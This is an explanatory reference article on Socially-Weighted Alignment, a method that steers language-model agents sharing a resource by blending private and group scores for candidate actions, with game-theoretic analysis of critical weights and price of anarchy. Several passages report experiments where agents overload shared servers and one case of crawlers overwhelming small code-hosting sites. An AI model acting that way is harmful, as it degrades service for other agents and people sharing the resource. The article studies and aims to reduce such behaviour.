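# Steering language-model agents toward group outcomes at decision time by scoring candidate actions

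## Background: agents that share resources, and steering without retraining

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model receives a description of the task and the situation so far, and produces text. Surrounding software turns that text into an action, such as a web search, a file edit or a request to another service, and returns the result to the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's industry department, describe this as a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing.

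Agents that run at the same time often share resources, such as an account with a limited number of requests, a code base, or a budget. An agent that does its own task well can then interfere with the others. One proposed remedy changes how each agent picks its next action, without retraining the language model. The agent lists a few possible actions, scores each for its effect on the agent's own task and on the group, and takes the one with the best weighted total.

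### Changing the weights or changing the choice

A language model's output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers its developer fixed during training. A developer can change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to adjust the weights until the output fits new examples or earns a higher reward. Fine-tuning requires data, computing time and some form of access to the weights, and the change applies wherever that version of the model runs.

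The alternative is to intervene at inference time, while the model is running, without changing its weights. An operator can rewrite the instructions in the prompt, or have the model produce several answers and keep one. The scoring method is an intervention of this kind. "Base model" will mean the pretrained language model inside an agent, whose weights stay fixed. The advantages of intervening this way are mostly practical. An operator can change a number in a decision rule between steps, and can apply the same rule to a different base model, including one that its developer offers only as a paid service. However, the unchanged model still writes the proposals, so the rule can only choose from those and any that someone else adds to the list.

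### Five agents and one service

*Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) states the method most directly. It analyses the method in a congestion game, where agents draw on a shared resource and each agent's use lowers the resource's value to the others. A small numerical version of this game is enough to introduce the concepts.

Five agents share a service with a capacity of 20 units per time step. Each may demand anything from 0 to 10 units, and gets one point for every unit it demands. Once total demand passes 20, every unit of excess costs the group 1.6 points. The five agents bear that loss equally, whoever caused it, so each loses 0.32 per unit of overload. In symbols, agent *i* receives

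R_i = x_i − (β/n) · max(0, X − C)

where x_i is its own demand, X the total demand, C the capacity, n the number of agents and β the severity, meaning the loss to the whole group from each unit of demand above capacity. The formula and the values n = 5, C = 20 and β = 1.6 are those of Mumcu and Yilmaz. They cap each agent's demand but give no figure for the cap, so the limit of 10 and the payoffs below are calculations made for this reference.

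| Demands | Total demand | Loss to each agent | Payoff of the first agent | Payoff of each other agent | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five demand 4 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| First demands 10, the others 4 | 26 | 1.92 | 8.08 | 2.08 | 16.4 |
| All five demand 10 | 50 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| First demands 4, the others 10 | 44 | 7.68 | −3.68 | 2.32 | 5.6 |

Suppose all five agents demand 4 units. An agent that raises its demand by one unit gains 1 point and loses 0.32, for a net gain of 0.68. The other four lose 0.32 each, or 1.28 together, so the group is 0.6 worse off. Economists call the loss to the other four an externality, and the agent that causes it has no reason to count it.

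The same calculation holds at every level of overload, and below capacity an extra unit carries no penalty. Demanding 10 is therefore an agent's best choice whatever the others do. When all five demand 10, each gets 0.4 points, a tenth of what each got when all demanded 4. They stay there because the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. As the last row of the table shows, an agent that returns to 4 drops from 0.4 to −3.68 points, while each of the others rises from 0.4 to 2.32.

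A social dilemma is a situation in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. The shared-resource version is usually called the tragedy of the commons, the name Garrett Hardin gave it in 1968.

The dilemma arises only when β is between 1 and 5. Below 1, the group would gain more from overload than it lost, so there would be no reason to prevent it. Above 5, an agent's own share of the loss would exceed the point it gains, and self-interest alone would hold demand at capacity. This range widens as the number of agents grows. With a hundred agents at the same severity, each would lose only 0.016 of a point from a unit of overload that reduces the group's total by 1.6 points. Overload also could not occur if the service refused any demand above 4. Such a limit is a quota, and Reid and colleagues list quotas, pricing and rationing among the controls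 for shared resources, so there are well-established alternatives to steering the agents' choices.

"Welfare" means the sum of the agents' payoffs unless another measure is named. In this game, maximising that sum determines how much the group should use but not who should use it. Welfare peaks at 20 however the 20 units are divided, even if two agents take 10 each and three take nothing.

### Where real agents meet the problem

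Mumcu and Yilmaz name three counterparts in working systems. Agents that call an outside service through the same API key (the credential that identifies a customer to the provider) share its rate limit, and if each retries failed requests at once, the retries can lock out the whole group. Agents in the same conversation share a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at a time, and long contributions can push out important earlier instructions. Agents that edit the same code base can produce merge conflicts, where the version-control software finds incompatible changes that somebody has to reconcile.

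The rate limit fits the game best, since demands add up and there is a threshold. Merge conflicts fit it less well because the damage depends more on which parts of the code the agents touch than on how much they edit in total. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats them as a scheduling problem, in which a planner gives agents running at the same time separate parts of the code before they start, then sets the order of the merges. Poor coordination can still cause large losses. In *CooperBench* (2026), a set of more than 600 programming tasks, success rates were on average 30% lower when two agents took one feature each than when one agent built both. A weight on group welfare is meant to address agents profiting at each other's expense, but a loss like that can arise even when no agent does so.

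Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether groups of language-model agents fall into real social dilemmas. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to the example. Five agents, which handle images, text, video, code and voice, share a server with a computing budget of 20 teraflops, and each requests between 2 and 8. If the requests total more than 20, the server multiplies each one by (20/total)². If all five agents request 8, each receives only 2, whereas requests for 4 would have been met in full. The temptation is the same as before. By a calculation made for this reference, an agent that goes from 4 to 8 while the others stay at 4 receives about 5.6 and leaves each of the others about 2.8.

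Huang and colleagues gave the agents two goals, doing their own task well and staying within capacity, and varied which goal, if either, the prompt put first. The agents also received a report on allocations and reductions every round. Overload persisted under all three prompts, though it was milder when the prompt put capacity first or left the order open. The experiment was small, with five rounds and three repetitions per condition, but it suggests that neither information nor a request for restraint reliably ends overload.

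*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a larger simulation. Three commercial models wrote strategies for social dilemmas, first in words and then as code, with instructions to be either selfish or collective. The study then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-up earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over 81% to 91% of the population, and welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the span from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, welfare stayed between 57% and 91%. Because the study assumed the copying rule and the prompts asked for selfish strategies, the result is evidence about what competition among users would reward, but only weak evidence about how a model behaves when nobody specifies an attitude. Willis and colleagues also cite a real case in which crawlers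 gathering training data for language models overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites.

Two other experiments show groups failing for reasons that the five-agent game leaves out. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let four copies of one model draw on a shared, self-renewing energy reserve and told each to keep its own supply going. With each of three model families, the group preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed the peak rate of renewal, and depleted it once demand did. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each later round at 95% of the one before, but would have depleted it under scarcity at 90%. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain this apparent tragedy of the commons, and the agents' behaviour resembled impatience. Giving the group more weight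 would not correct that if the group score also covered only the current round.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents had one job each and chose between two simulated servers, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. After seeing a record that the larger server was working again, agents built on Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose it, so only six jobs went through when eight could have. Any one agent would have done better by switching to the idle server, where its job was certain to succeed, than by staying at the crowded one, where its chance was six in nine. Switching would also have helped the group. The agents didn't split up because they were identical and made identical choices, and caring more about the group's total does not by itself make their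 choices differ.

### The method in four steps

Socially-Weighted Alignment (SWA), as Mumcu and Yilmaz call their framework, aims at the externality. At each decision an agent goes through these steps:

1. Propose. The base model produces a handful of candidate actions, the actions the agent considers before it commits to one. The designer may add some fixed ones, so that the list includes sensible options.
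2. Score twice. Each candidate gets a private score for how well it serves the agent's own task, and a group score for how it is expected to affect the welfare of all agents.
3. Blend. The agent multiplies the private score by 1 − λ and the group score by λ, and adds the two. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the social weight.
4. Choose. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest total.

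Suppose an agent's request to a busy service has just failed. In this invented example, retrying at once has a private score of 0.9 and a group score of 0.2, while waiting a minute has a private score of 0.5 and a group score of 0.8. At a social weight of 0.3, the totals are 0.69 for retrying and 0.59 for waiting, so the agent retries. At a weight of 0.6, they are 0.48 and 0.68, so it waits. The model and the two proposals are the same in both cases. In the congestion game, the weight at which the choice switches can be calculated in advance from the number of agents and the severity.

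How well the steering works depends mostly on the scores. These can come from the base model itself, from a second model acting as judge, or from a formula if the rules governing the shared resource are known.

It also matters who sets the weight. A single operator that runs all five agents can give them all the same λ and benefit from the result. This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations, because the owner of a restrained agent is worse off while the others gain, as in the last row of the table. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint does not work between organisations, because whoever holds back soon loses out to those who do not, and that the shared environment has to enforce the limits.

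### Where the idea comes from

Both halves of the method have precedents. Economists have long modelled altruism by letting a person's utility include some fraction of other people's, and have studied how games change when players care about each other to a given degree. The blended total has that form. The other half is generating options and evaluating them at the moment of choice, which reinforcement learning researchers call decision-time planning. A chess program does this when it examines possible moves on its turn instead of looking up a stored reply. Mumcu and Yilmaz cite neither tradition. They take their game from Hardin's commons and Robert Rosenthal's 1973 work on congestion games, so their method resembles the older work only in form, but closely enough that results from the older theory carry over.

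The direct literature is small and consists mainly of one preprint from February 2026. In it, Mumcu and Yilmaz test the rule in a single simulated game with five small base models and report that overload falls as the social weight rises.

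## The blended objective and the weight at which behaviour changes

In the retry example, the agent switches from retrying to waiting at a social weight of 0.4, where the two actions have equal totals. That figure comes from four invented scores. In the congestion game, formulas give both the payoffs and the weight at which an agent stops gaining from extra demand.

### The objective

Mumcu and Yilmaz replace each agent's payoff with the utility

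U_i = (1 − λ) · R_i + λ · W/n

Here W is welfare, so W/n is the average payoff in the group, including agent i's own. Dividing by n keeps the two terms on a similar scale. Without this, the group term in a group of five would be five times as large, and the same λ would give far more weight to the others' payoffs.

At λ = 0 the agent pursues only its own payoff, which led all five agents to demand 10 units. At λ = 1 it maximises the group's average payoff, so it still gives its own payoff the same weight as every other agent's.

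For λ between 0 and 1, collecting the terms gives the agent's own payoff a weight of 1 − λ + λ/n and each other agent's payoff a weight of λ/n. In a group of five at λ = 0.5, these weights are 0.6 and 0.1. The agent's own payoff therefore counts six times as much as any other agent's, even though λ = 0.5 seems to split the weight evenly between the agent and the group.

W is the sum of the payoffs R, not the utilities U, so an agent counts what the others receive from the resource without adding their concern for the group as a further benefit.

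The new utilities define a new game with the same agents and actions, but its Nash equilibria depend on U instead of R. Mumcu and Yilmaz set up the framework for many time steps, discount later payoffs, and allow each agent its own λ. But their theorem covers only a single decision in which all agents have the same λ.

### Deriving the critical weight

Suppose total demand X already exceeds capacity C, and agent i considers one more unit.

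1. Its own payoff is R_i = x_i − (β/n)(X − C). The extra unit adds 1 point and costs the agent its share of the loss, so R_i changes by 1 − β/n.
2. Adding up all the payoffs gives W = X − β(X − C). The extra unit adds 1 point for the group and costs it β, so W changes by 1 − β.
3. The utility therefore changes by (1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + (λ/n)(1 − β).
4. Multiplying by n, which does not affect the sign, gives (1 − λ)(n − β) + λ(1 − β), and this simplifies to (n − β) − λ(n − 1).
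5. The result is zero or negative exactly when λ is at least (n − β)/(n − 1).

That last fraction is the critical weight:

λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1)

For five agents, the weight at which behaviour changes is 3.4/4, or 0.85, at a severity of 1.6, and 2/4, or 0.5, at a severity of 3. The table, calculated for this reference, applies step 3 to both cases.

| Social weight λ | Change in U from one more unit, β = 1.6 | Change in U from one more unit, β = 3 |
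|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.40 |

The formula also matches the limits of the dilemma: the critical weight is 1 at β = 1 and 0 at β = n.

In this game, raising λ lowers the value the agent places on its gain but doesn't change the weight it gives to the damage. The loss from overload falls equally on everyone, so an agent's own loss and the average loss are both β/n per unit, and so is any blend of the two. The agent keeps the whole point it gains from an extra unit, whereas the group average rises by only 1/n. At λ = 0.85 in a group of five, the gain from an extra unit is worth 0.15 + 0.85/5 = 0.32 to the agent, which equals its share of the loss at a severity of β = 1.6.

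### What the theorem establishes

By the theorem, agents at or above λ* gain nothing by raising demand once the service is overloaded, but they don't necessarily reduce it. At exactly λ*, an agent is indifferent between all levels of demand that leave the service overloaded, so all five agents demanding 10 is still an equilibrium. Above λ*, an agent gains by cutting back, but the gain can be very small. At a severity of 1.6 and λ = 0.9, each unit it cuts raises its utility by only 0.04.

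Below capacity, U rises with demand at every λ. When λ is above λ*, an agent therefore maximises U by using whatever capacity the others leave and no more, so total demand equals capacity at every equilibrium. The agents may not reach an equilibrium, however. If five agents each see 5 free units and each takes all 5, the service is overloaded again, so the outcome also depends on how the agents adjust to each other.

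The theorem also does not determine how the capacity is divided. If two agents take all 20 units and three take nothing, no agent with λ above λ* can raise its utility by changing its claim. At λ = 0.9, an agent with nothing would lower its utility by 0.04 if it claimed a unit, because the claim would overload the service and the agent's utility includes the harm to the group.

### The same preference on other scales

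A critical weight of 0.85 sounds like near-total devotion to the group. Much of that impression comes from the averaging. Economists and computer scientists who study altruism in games often write the same preference as

R_i + r · (sum of the other agents' payoffs)

where the agent's own payoff has weight 1. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, calls r the altruism coefficient. He obtains this expression from a blend that looks almost the same as SWA's, with 1 − r on the agent's own payoff and r on the undivided sum of everyone's payoffs.

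To convert one weight into the other, divide U by the weight that it gives to the agent's own payoff. The division leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, and the weight on each other agent becomes

r = λ / (n − λ(n − 1))

For five agents, λ = 0.85 becomes r = 0.53 and λ = 0.5 becomes r = 0.17. The threshold for r also follows directly from the payoffs, as the agent's gain from an extra unit under overload divided by the others' total loss. At a severity of 1.6 that is 0.68/1.28, or 0.53. In general,

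r* = (n − β) / (β(n − 1))

which is λ* divided by β. This conversion and the resulting thresholds are arithmetic done for this reference and do not appear in Mumcu and Yilmaz. An agent at the critical weight thus values another agent's point at about half of its own when the severity is 1.6, and at a sixth of its own when the severity is 3.

In this form the condition resembles Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, which predicts that an individual will help another when the benefit to the other, multiplied by their degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to itself. In the congestion game, restraint corresponds to helping and r to relatedness. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) cites Hamilton's rule in support of linear models of altruism.

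SWA's exact formula also predates language-model agents. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) compare four ways of building altruism into a game. One of them is SWA's utility, which they credit to Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*. It gives a player 1 − β of its own payoff plus β/n of the total, where β is their symbol for the weight, not the severity. They prove that the four versions are equivalent once the weights are converted, except where one version lets a player value others above itself. The table applies their conversions to the five-agent game, again as a calculation made for this reference.

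| How the objective combines payoffs | Critical weight, severity 1.6 | Critical weight, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − λ) · own + λ · average of all (SWA) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| own + r · sum of the others | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| own + α · sum of all | 1.13 | 0.20 |
| (1 − δ) · own + δ · sum of the others | 0.35 | 0.14 |

All four numbers in a column describe the same agent, so a reader who doesn't know the formula can tell little from a weight about how strongly others' outcomes count in the agent's choices. Comparing weights from different papers can be badly misleading.

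The third row can also be used to check the theorem. Apt and Schäfer define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible welfare is also a Nash equilibrium. They find it by starting from such an outcome and taking the ratio of a player's gain from deviating to the group's loss. With total demand at 20 and a severity of 1.6, the ratio for one more unit is 0.68/0.6, or 1.13, which converts to λ = 0.85. Their general method, published 15 years earlier, therefore gives the same number.

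Current work on language models also uses the summed scale. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents built on Gemini Pro play two games, bidding for a shared resource and choosing production quantities. They describe the agents' behaviour as if each maximised its own payoff plus θ times the sum of the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for acting differently from the others. Their θ corresponds to r. In a group of five, θ = 0.5 would be λ = 0.83, just short of the critical weight at a severity of 1.6.

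A designer sets λ, whereas Yao and colleagues infer θ from the agents' actions and written reasoning. In their model, θ shrinks as the last round approaches and collapses when another agent stops cooperating. Their cooperative prompt told the agents that everyone would profit from lower bids, so the inferred concern for others may be due in large part to the prompt.

### What happens as the group grows

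The choice of scale matters most when the number of agents changes. The next table gives thresholds calculated for this report, covering larger groups at the same two severities.

| Number of agents | λ*, β = 1.6 | r*, β = 1.6 | λ*, β = 3 | r*, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.850 | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.583 | 0.778 | 0.259 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.617 | 0.959 | 0.320 |
| Limit for very large groups | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.333 |

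As n grows, λ* approaches 1 at any fixed severity, while r* levels off at 1/β. With fifty agents at a severity of 1.6, SWA needs a group weight of at least 0.988. At that minimum, an agent still values each other agent's payoff at only about 0.62 of its own. The required weight is this high mainly because the average divides every other agent's loss by fifty.

The gap between the threshold λ* and 1 is (β − 1)/(n − 1). At a severity of β = 1.6, the gap is 0.15 for five agents and 0.012 for fifty. If a designer with fifty agents tried weights in steps of 0.1, only λ = 1 would be above the threshold.

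Chen and colleagues face the same difficulty when they let the number of players go to infinity. A single driver among infinitely many has no effect on total travel time, so a blend of own cost and total cost would give the driver no reason to consider others. They therefore replace the total cost with its rate of change, the extra cost per unit of added traffic. They remark that infinitesimally small players can act altruistically only if they give infinitesimally small weight to their own payoffs, and λ* shows the same pattern.

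At a severity of 1.6, a setting of λ = 0.9 is enough for up to seven agents. With an eighth, every agent gains from overload again. A weight of r = 0.65, which is above 1/β, is enough for a group of any size. An operator whose group changes size would therefore do better to fix r and recompute λ from it each time.

These results assume that the severity stays the same as the group grows, so more agents share a fixed amount of damage. Two standard games that Apt and Schäfer analyse show how much the results depend on this assumption.

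In a public goods game, n players pay into a common pot, the organiser multiplies the pot by a factor c, and everyone receives an equal share. A player who keeps back one unit gains 1 − c/n, just as an agent under overload gains 1 − β/n from one more unit. Apt and Schäfer's threshold for this game, converted to SWA's scale, is (n − c)/(n − 1), which is λ* with c in place of β. The temptation to keep money back grows with the number of players, because each player's share of the return on that money shrinks.

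In their many-player prisoner's dilemma, each player who cooperates pays a cost and gives every other player a fixed benefit. Each act of cooperation benefits more people in a larger group, so the weight needed for full cooperation is lower. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, a calculation made for this reference puts that weight at 0.67 on SWA's scale for two players and 0.34 for fifty.

In a shared service, λ* can rise or fall as the group grows. If overload wastes a fixed number of requests, each agent in a larger group bears less of the loss, and λ* rises. If overload instead locks every agent out for a minute, each additional agent adds to the total damage. For example, if each agent loses 0.32 points per unit of overload regardless of group size, the severity for n agents is 0.32n, and λ* falls from 0.85 with five agents to 0.69 with fifty. An operator therefore needs to know how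 total damage changes with group size before scaling λ to match it.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The derivation assumes that all agents gain equally from a unit of the resource. If one of the five gained 2 points per unit instead of 1, at a severity of 1.6, no weight up to 1 would stop it from overloading the service. Overloading would also be the right choice by the welfare measure, since each extra unit would add 2 points to the group's total and subtract 1.6. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that real groups combine different roles, such as a manager and a coder. They expect the single threshold to become a boundary across the agents' separate weights, but leave deriving it to later research.

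The assumption of one common λ affects how points are divided among agents more than it affects total welfare. Whether an agent gains from overload depends only on its own weight, so the same λ* applies to each agent individually. Restrained agents can compensate for a few self-interested ones, but they receive less as a result. In the following cases, calculated for this reference, some agents are self-interested (λ = 0) and the rest have λ = 0.9, with a severity of 1.6 and a limit of 10 units per agent. With one self-interested agent, that agent takes 10 units, the other four share the remaining 10, and welfare is still 20. With three, those agents alone demand 30 units. The other two cut their demand to zero and still lose 3.2 points each, while the self-interested agents receive 6.8 each, and welfare falls to 14.

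The derivation also assumes that each agent knows exactly how one more unit affects the group. In practice, the agent has to estimate this, and Mumcu and Yilmaz concede that a noisy or late estimate could weaken the effect of λ. Even with good estimates, the threshold moves if the private and group scores are on different scales from R_i and W/n. The agents that Yao and colleagues studied made up for missing payoff information by assuming that the others' payoffs were like their own, which works in a group of identical agents but can fail elsewhere.

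The sharp threshold comes from the linear penalty. Each unit of overload adds the same penalty, so the incentive to add another unit has the same sign whether the excess is small or large. Many resources, however, degrade gradually. Apt and Schäfer analyse a version of the tragedy of the commons in which each player takes a fraction s of the resource and receives s(1 − S), where S is the total that all players take. Welfare peaks at S = 0.5 and changes little near that point, so a small increase by one player barely harms the group. If five players take 0.1 each and one of them goes to 0.11, that player gains 0.0039 and the group loses only 0.0001. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the step shrinks, so no λ below 1 makes the best outcome an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer find the same for competition between firms that choose how much to produce.

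The weight can still help in such games. In calculations made for this reference, with five players who take equal amounts, equilibrium welfare is 56% of its maximum when λ = 0, 75% when λ = 0.5 and 95% when λ = 0.85. Every increase in λ helps in this game, but in some other congestion games more altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse. A designer should therefore not expect to find a single weight at which the problem disappears for a service that slows down gradually under load.

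## When more weight on the group makes outcomes worse

In the five-agent game, a higher social weight never lowers welfare, but in some other games with shared resources, agents that care more about each other can settle on a worse outcome than selfish agents would. Even where welfare rises, the gain may go to a few agents or come at the expense of people the welfare measure leaves out.

### The price of anarchy

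The price of anarchy measures the harm from uncoordinated choices. It is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any combination of choices could achieve. It equals 1 when every equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost, and 2 when the worst equilibrium has twice that cost. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the highest ratio that any game in the class can produce. Altruism changes which outcomes are equilibria, but the ratio is still calculated only from the costs that players actually bear.

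Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, report how this ratio depends on altruism in linear atomic congestion games. Each player in such a game chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the delay on each resource rises in a straight line with the number of users. "Atomic" means that a single player is large enough to change the delay noticeably. If every player puts a weight of 1 − α on its own cost and α on the total cost, the price of anarchy is

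(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

The bound rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists. It is tight, so no lower figure would hold for every game in the class.

The opposite happens when all players have the same options and each picks a single resource, such as one of several servers. The bound is then 4/(3 + α), which falls from 1.33 to 1 as altruism increases.

The total in this formula is not divided by the number of players, so α is the altruism coefficient r, not the social weight λ. *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (Bilò and Vinci) uses a different scale, with weight 1 − θ on a player's own cost and θ on the sum of the others' costs. A player values everyone equally at θ = 0.5 and values each other player more than itself above 0.5. The table, calculated for this reference, converts the weights for a group of five.

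| λ | r (same as α) | θ | Bound when players choose sets of resources | Bound when players have the same options and pick one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 2.81 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The bounds cover groups of every size, so the worst case for five agents may be milder.

### How altruistic agents get stuck

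An example made up for this reference shows why altruism helps when each agent picks one server. Two agents have one job each. The fast server takes 1 minute for one job, or 2 minutes each for two. A back-up server always takes 2.5 minutes. Selfish agents both use the fast server, for a total of 4 minutes. If one of them moved to the back-up, its own job would take half a minute longer and the other's would take a full minute less. That single move would cut the total to 3.5 minutes, the lowest possible, and an agent makes it once r exceeds 0.5.

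Altruism can make outcomes worse when an improvement takes two moves and the first makes things worse. Milchtaich gives an example with two players and four resources, which can be read as two agents choosing among four machines. Each agent runs its job either on machine A alone or on any two of machines B, C and D.

| Machine | Cost to its user if there is one | Cost to each user if there are two |
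|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 5 |

In the best outcome, one agent uses B and C while the other uses B and D. Each has a cost of 7.5, for a total of 15. If the first agent instead uses A, at a cost of 10, and the second uses C and D, at a cost of 6, the total is 16. Switching to B and C would lower the first agent's cost to 8.5, but crowding on C would raise the second agent's cost to 8. A selfish agent switches anyway. The second agent can then lower its own cost by moving from C to B, which produces the best outcome.

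An altruistic agent may never make the first move, because moving saves it 1.5 but leaves the other agent worse off by 2. The outcome with a total of 16 is therefore an equilibrium when r is at least 0.75, or a social weight of at least about 0.86 for two agents. The best outcome is an equilibrium at every r from 0 to 1, but high altruism adds a worse one where the agents can get stuck.

Chen and colleagues explain the general pattern similarly. A change by one player can affect many others, and altruists give more weight to those effects, so more outcomes are stable. The best stable outcome may well improve while the worst deteriorates. In linear atomic games, their upper bound on the ratio for the best equilibrium is 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

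The bad equilibrium in Milchtaich's example is only 7% worse than the best outcome. The damage can be much larger when agents split a fixed bill. In another invented case, two agents share a subscription that costs 10 a month, although a plan that costs 1 would serve both. An agent that switches alone pays 1 instead of 5, but leaves the other to pay the full 10. A selfish agent switches, and the other soon follows. A fully altruistic agent stays, however expensive the old subscription is, because switching alone would raise the combined bill from 10 to 11. For such games, Chen and colleagues prove a tight bound of n/(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1.

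In both examples, the agent evaluates its move as if the other agent's choice were fixed. An SWA agent has the same problem if its group score estimates the effect of a candidate action without accounting for how the others will respond. Setting λ to 1 does not solve this problem. Hoefer and Skopalik point out in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that an equilibrium among full altruists is only an outcome that no single player can improve by changing their move, and some of these outcomes are not the best available.

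A shared plan can solve this problem. In Bilò and Vinci's model, someone announces a strategy for every player in advance. Each player then weighs its own cost against the extra cost it would impose on the others if they followed the announcement. When the announced plan is the best one, the price of anarchy in linear games falls from 2.5 for selfish players to exactly 1 at θ = 0.5, or r = 1. In the machine example, the agent on A would expect the other to use B and D, so it would count the harm of switching to B and C as 1 instead of 2. It would therefore switch even as a full altruist.

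But someone has to work out the plan, and if the announced plan is 10% worse than the best one, the guarantee weakens by the same factor. Bilò and Vinci also find that too much altruism is harmful even with a perfect plan, because the ratio rises again above θ = 0.5 and grows without bound as θ approaches 1. SWA's formula cannot reach that range, since even λ = 1 only weighs all agents equally.

### Raising the weight within one game

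Milchtaich argues that one can infer little from a rising price of anarchy about what happens when a given group becomes more altruistic. The ratio for a class of games comes from its worst game, which can differ at each level of altruism. In the two-server example, the bound of 4/(3 + r) is reached when the back-up server takes 2 + r minutes, so the worst case has a back-up time of 2 minutes at r = 0 and 2.5 minutes at r = 0.5. A designer who changes the weight usually has one game and wants to know how its outcome will change.

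In Milchtaich's analysis, the effect of putting more weight on the group depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. He calls an equilibrium stable if players who move one at a time to a nearby alternative lose on average. He proves that welfare rises with the weight r when the equilibrium shifts smoothly and remains stable, and falls when the equilibrium is definitely unstable. In one of his examples, two players share a resource with an unusual cost curve, and the game has two equilibria. As r rises, both players do better at the stable equilibrium and worse at the unstable one. This is reassuring if groups tend to leave unstable equilibria, but that is an assumption, because his definition of stability does not include a model of how agents adjust.

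Agents in the machine example choose among a few separate options, so the result about smooth shifts does not apply. For such cases Milchtaich uses a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly what an agent gains when it alone changes its choice. The outcome with the highest potential is an equilibrium, and welfare at that outcome never falls as r rises. This guarantee doesn't cover the bad equilibrium in the machine example, which does not have the highest potential.

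Two classes of games avoid the problem altogether:

- **Divisible demand.** If players can split their demand among several options and costs are linear, all equilibria have the same welfare, and it never falls as r rises. The price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 + r) + 1/2, which goes from 1.5 to 1. In a three-player example, the total cost falls from 9.69 at r = 0 to its minimum of 9 at r = 1/3, and then stays there.
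- **Very large populations.** If each player's effect on the others is negligible, welfare also never falls as r rises, and it reaches its maximum at r = 1. This requires that each additional user adds more to the total cost than the one before.

SWA's game most resembles the first class, because an agent that may demand anything from 0 to 10 units is in effect dividing ten units between using the service and staying idle. The match is inexact because SWA's agents share the loss from overload equally, whereas players in Milchtaich's games bear losses in proportion to their use. Still, a calculation made for this reference shows that the game has a potential function, X − (β/n) · max(0, X − C), and that raising λ never makes its worst equilibrium worse. At a severity of 1.6, welfare at that equilibrium jumps from 2 to 20 once λ passes the critical weight.

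Researchers therefore cannot use SWA's game to test whether a high weight would trap agents in a bad equilibrium. They would need a game in which agents choose among combinations of resources, as they do when a task needs several services or several parts of a code base.

Milchtaich also assumes that everyone has the same r. When only some agents are altruistic, the group may never settle. Hoefer and Skopalik describe four agents and two identical servers, where a job takes 4 minutes if the server has one user, 8 if two, 9 if three and 11 if four. Four selfish agents split evenly, for a total of 32 minutes. Four full altruists settle with three on one server and one on the other, for a total of 31. If only one agent is altruistic, it leaves an even split for the other server, lowering the total to 31. A selfish agent on the crowded server then moves to cut its own time from 9 minutes to 8,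 which restores the even split, and the altruist moves again. The total never exceeds 32, so the harm comes mainly from the constant switching. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that such cycles cannot occur if delays rise linearly with the number of users, even when agents differ in how altruistic they are.

### Sum, minimum or product

Milchtaich's theorems about stability hold for any measure of group welfare. Under the theorems' conditions, putting more weight on a measure improves that measure but can worsen anything it leaves out. For example, putting more weight on the sum of individual payoffs can worsen how those payoffs are distributed.

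Suppose three agents work for different customers and share a service. The third agent chooses which of three schedules they follow. The payoffs are invented.

| Schedule | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 10, 6, 1 | 17 | 1 | 60 |
| Mixed | 6, 5, 3 | 14 | 3 | 90 |
| Equal | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 |

Each measure favours a different schedule. If the third agent uses SWA's formula, it chooses the equal schedule when λ is below 0.6, the mixed one when λ is between 0.6 and 0.67, and the efficient one when λ is above 0.67. Raising the weight increases the sum from 12 to 17 and cuts the lowest payoff from 4 to 1. An operator that owns all three agents and benefits from their work may be happy with this, but the third customer, whose agent now achieves a quarter as much, probably would not be.

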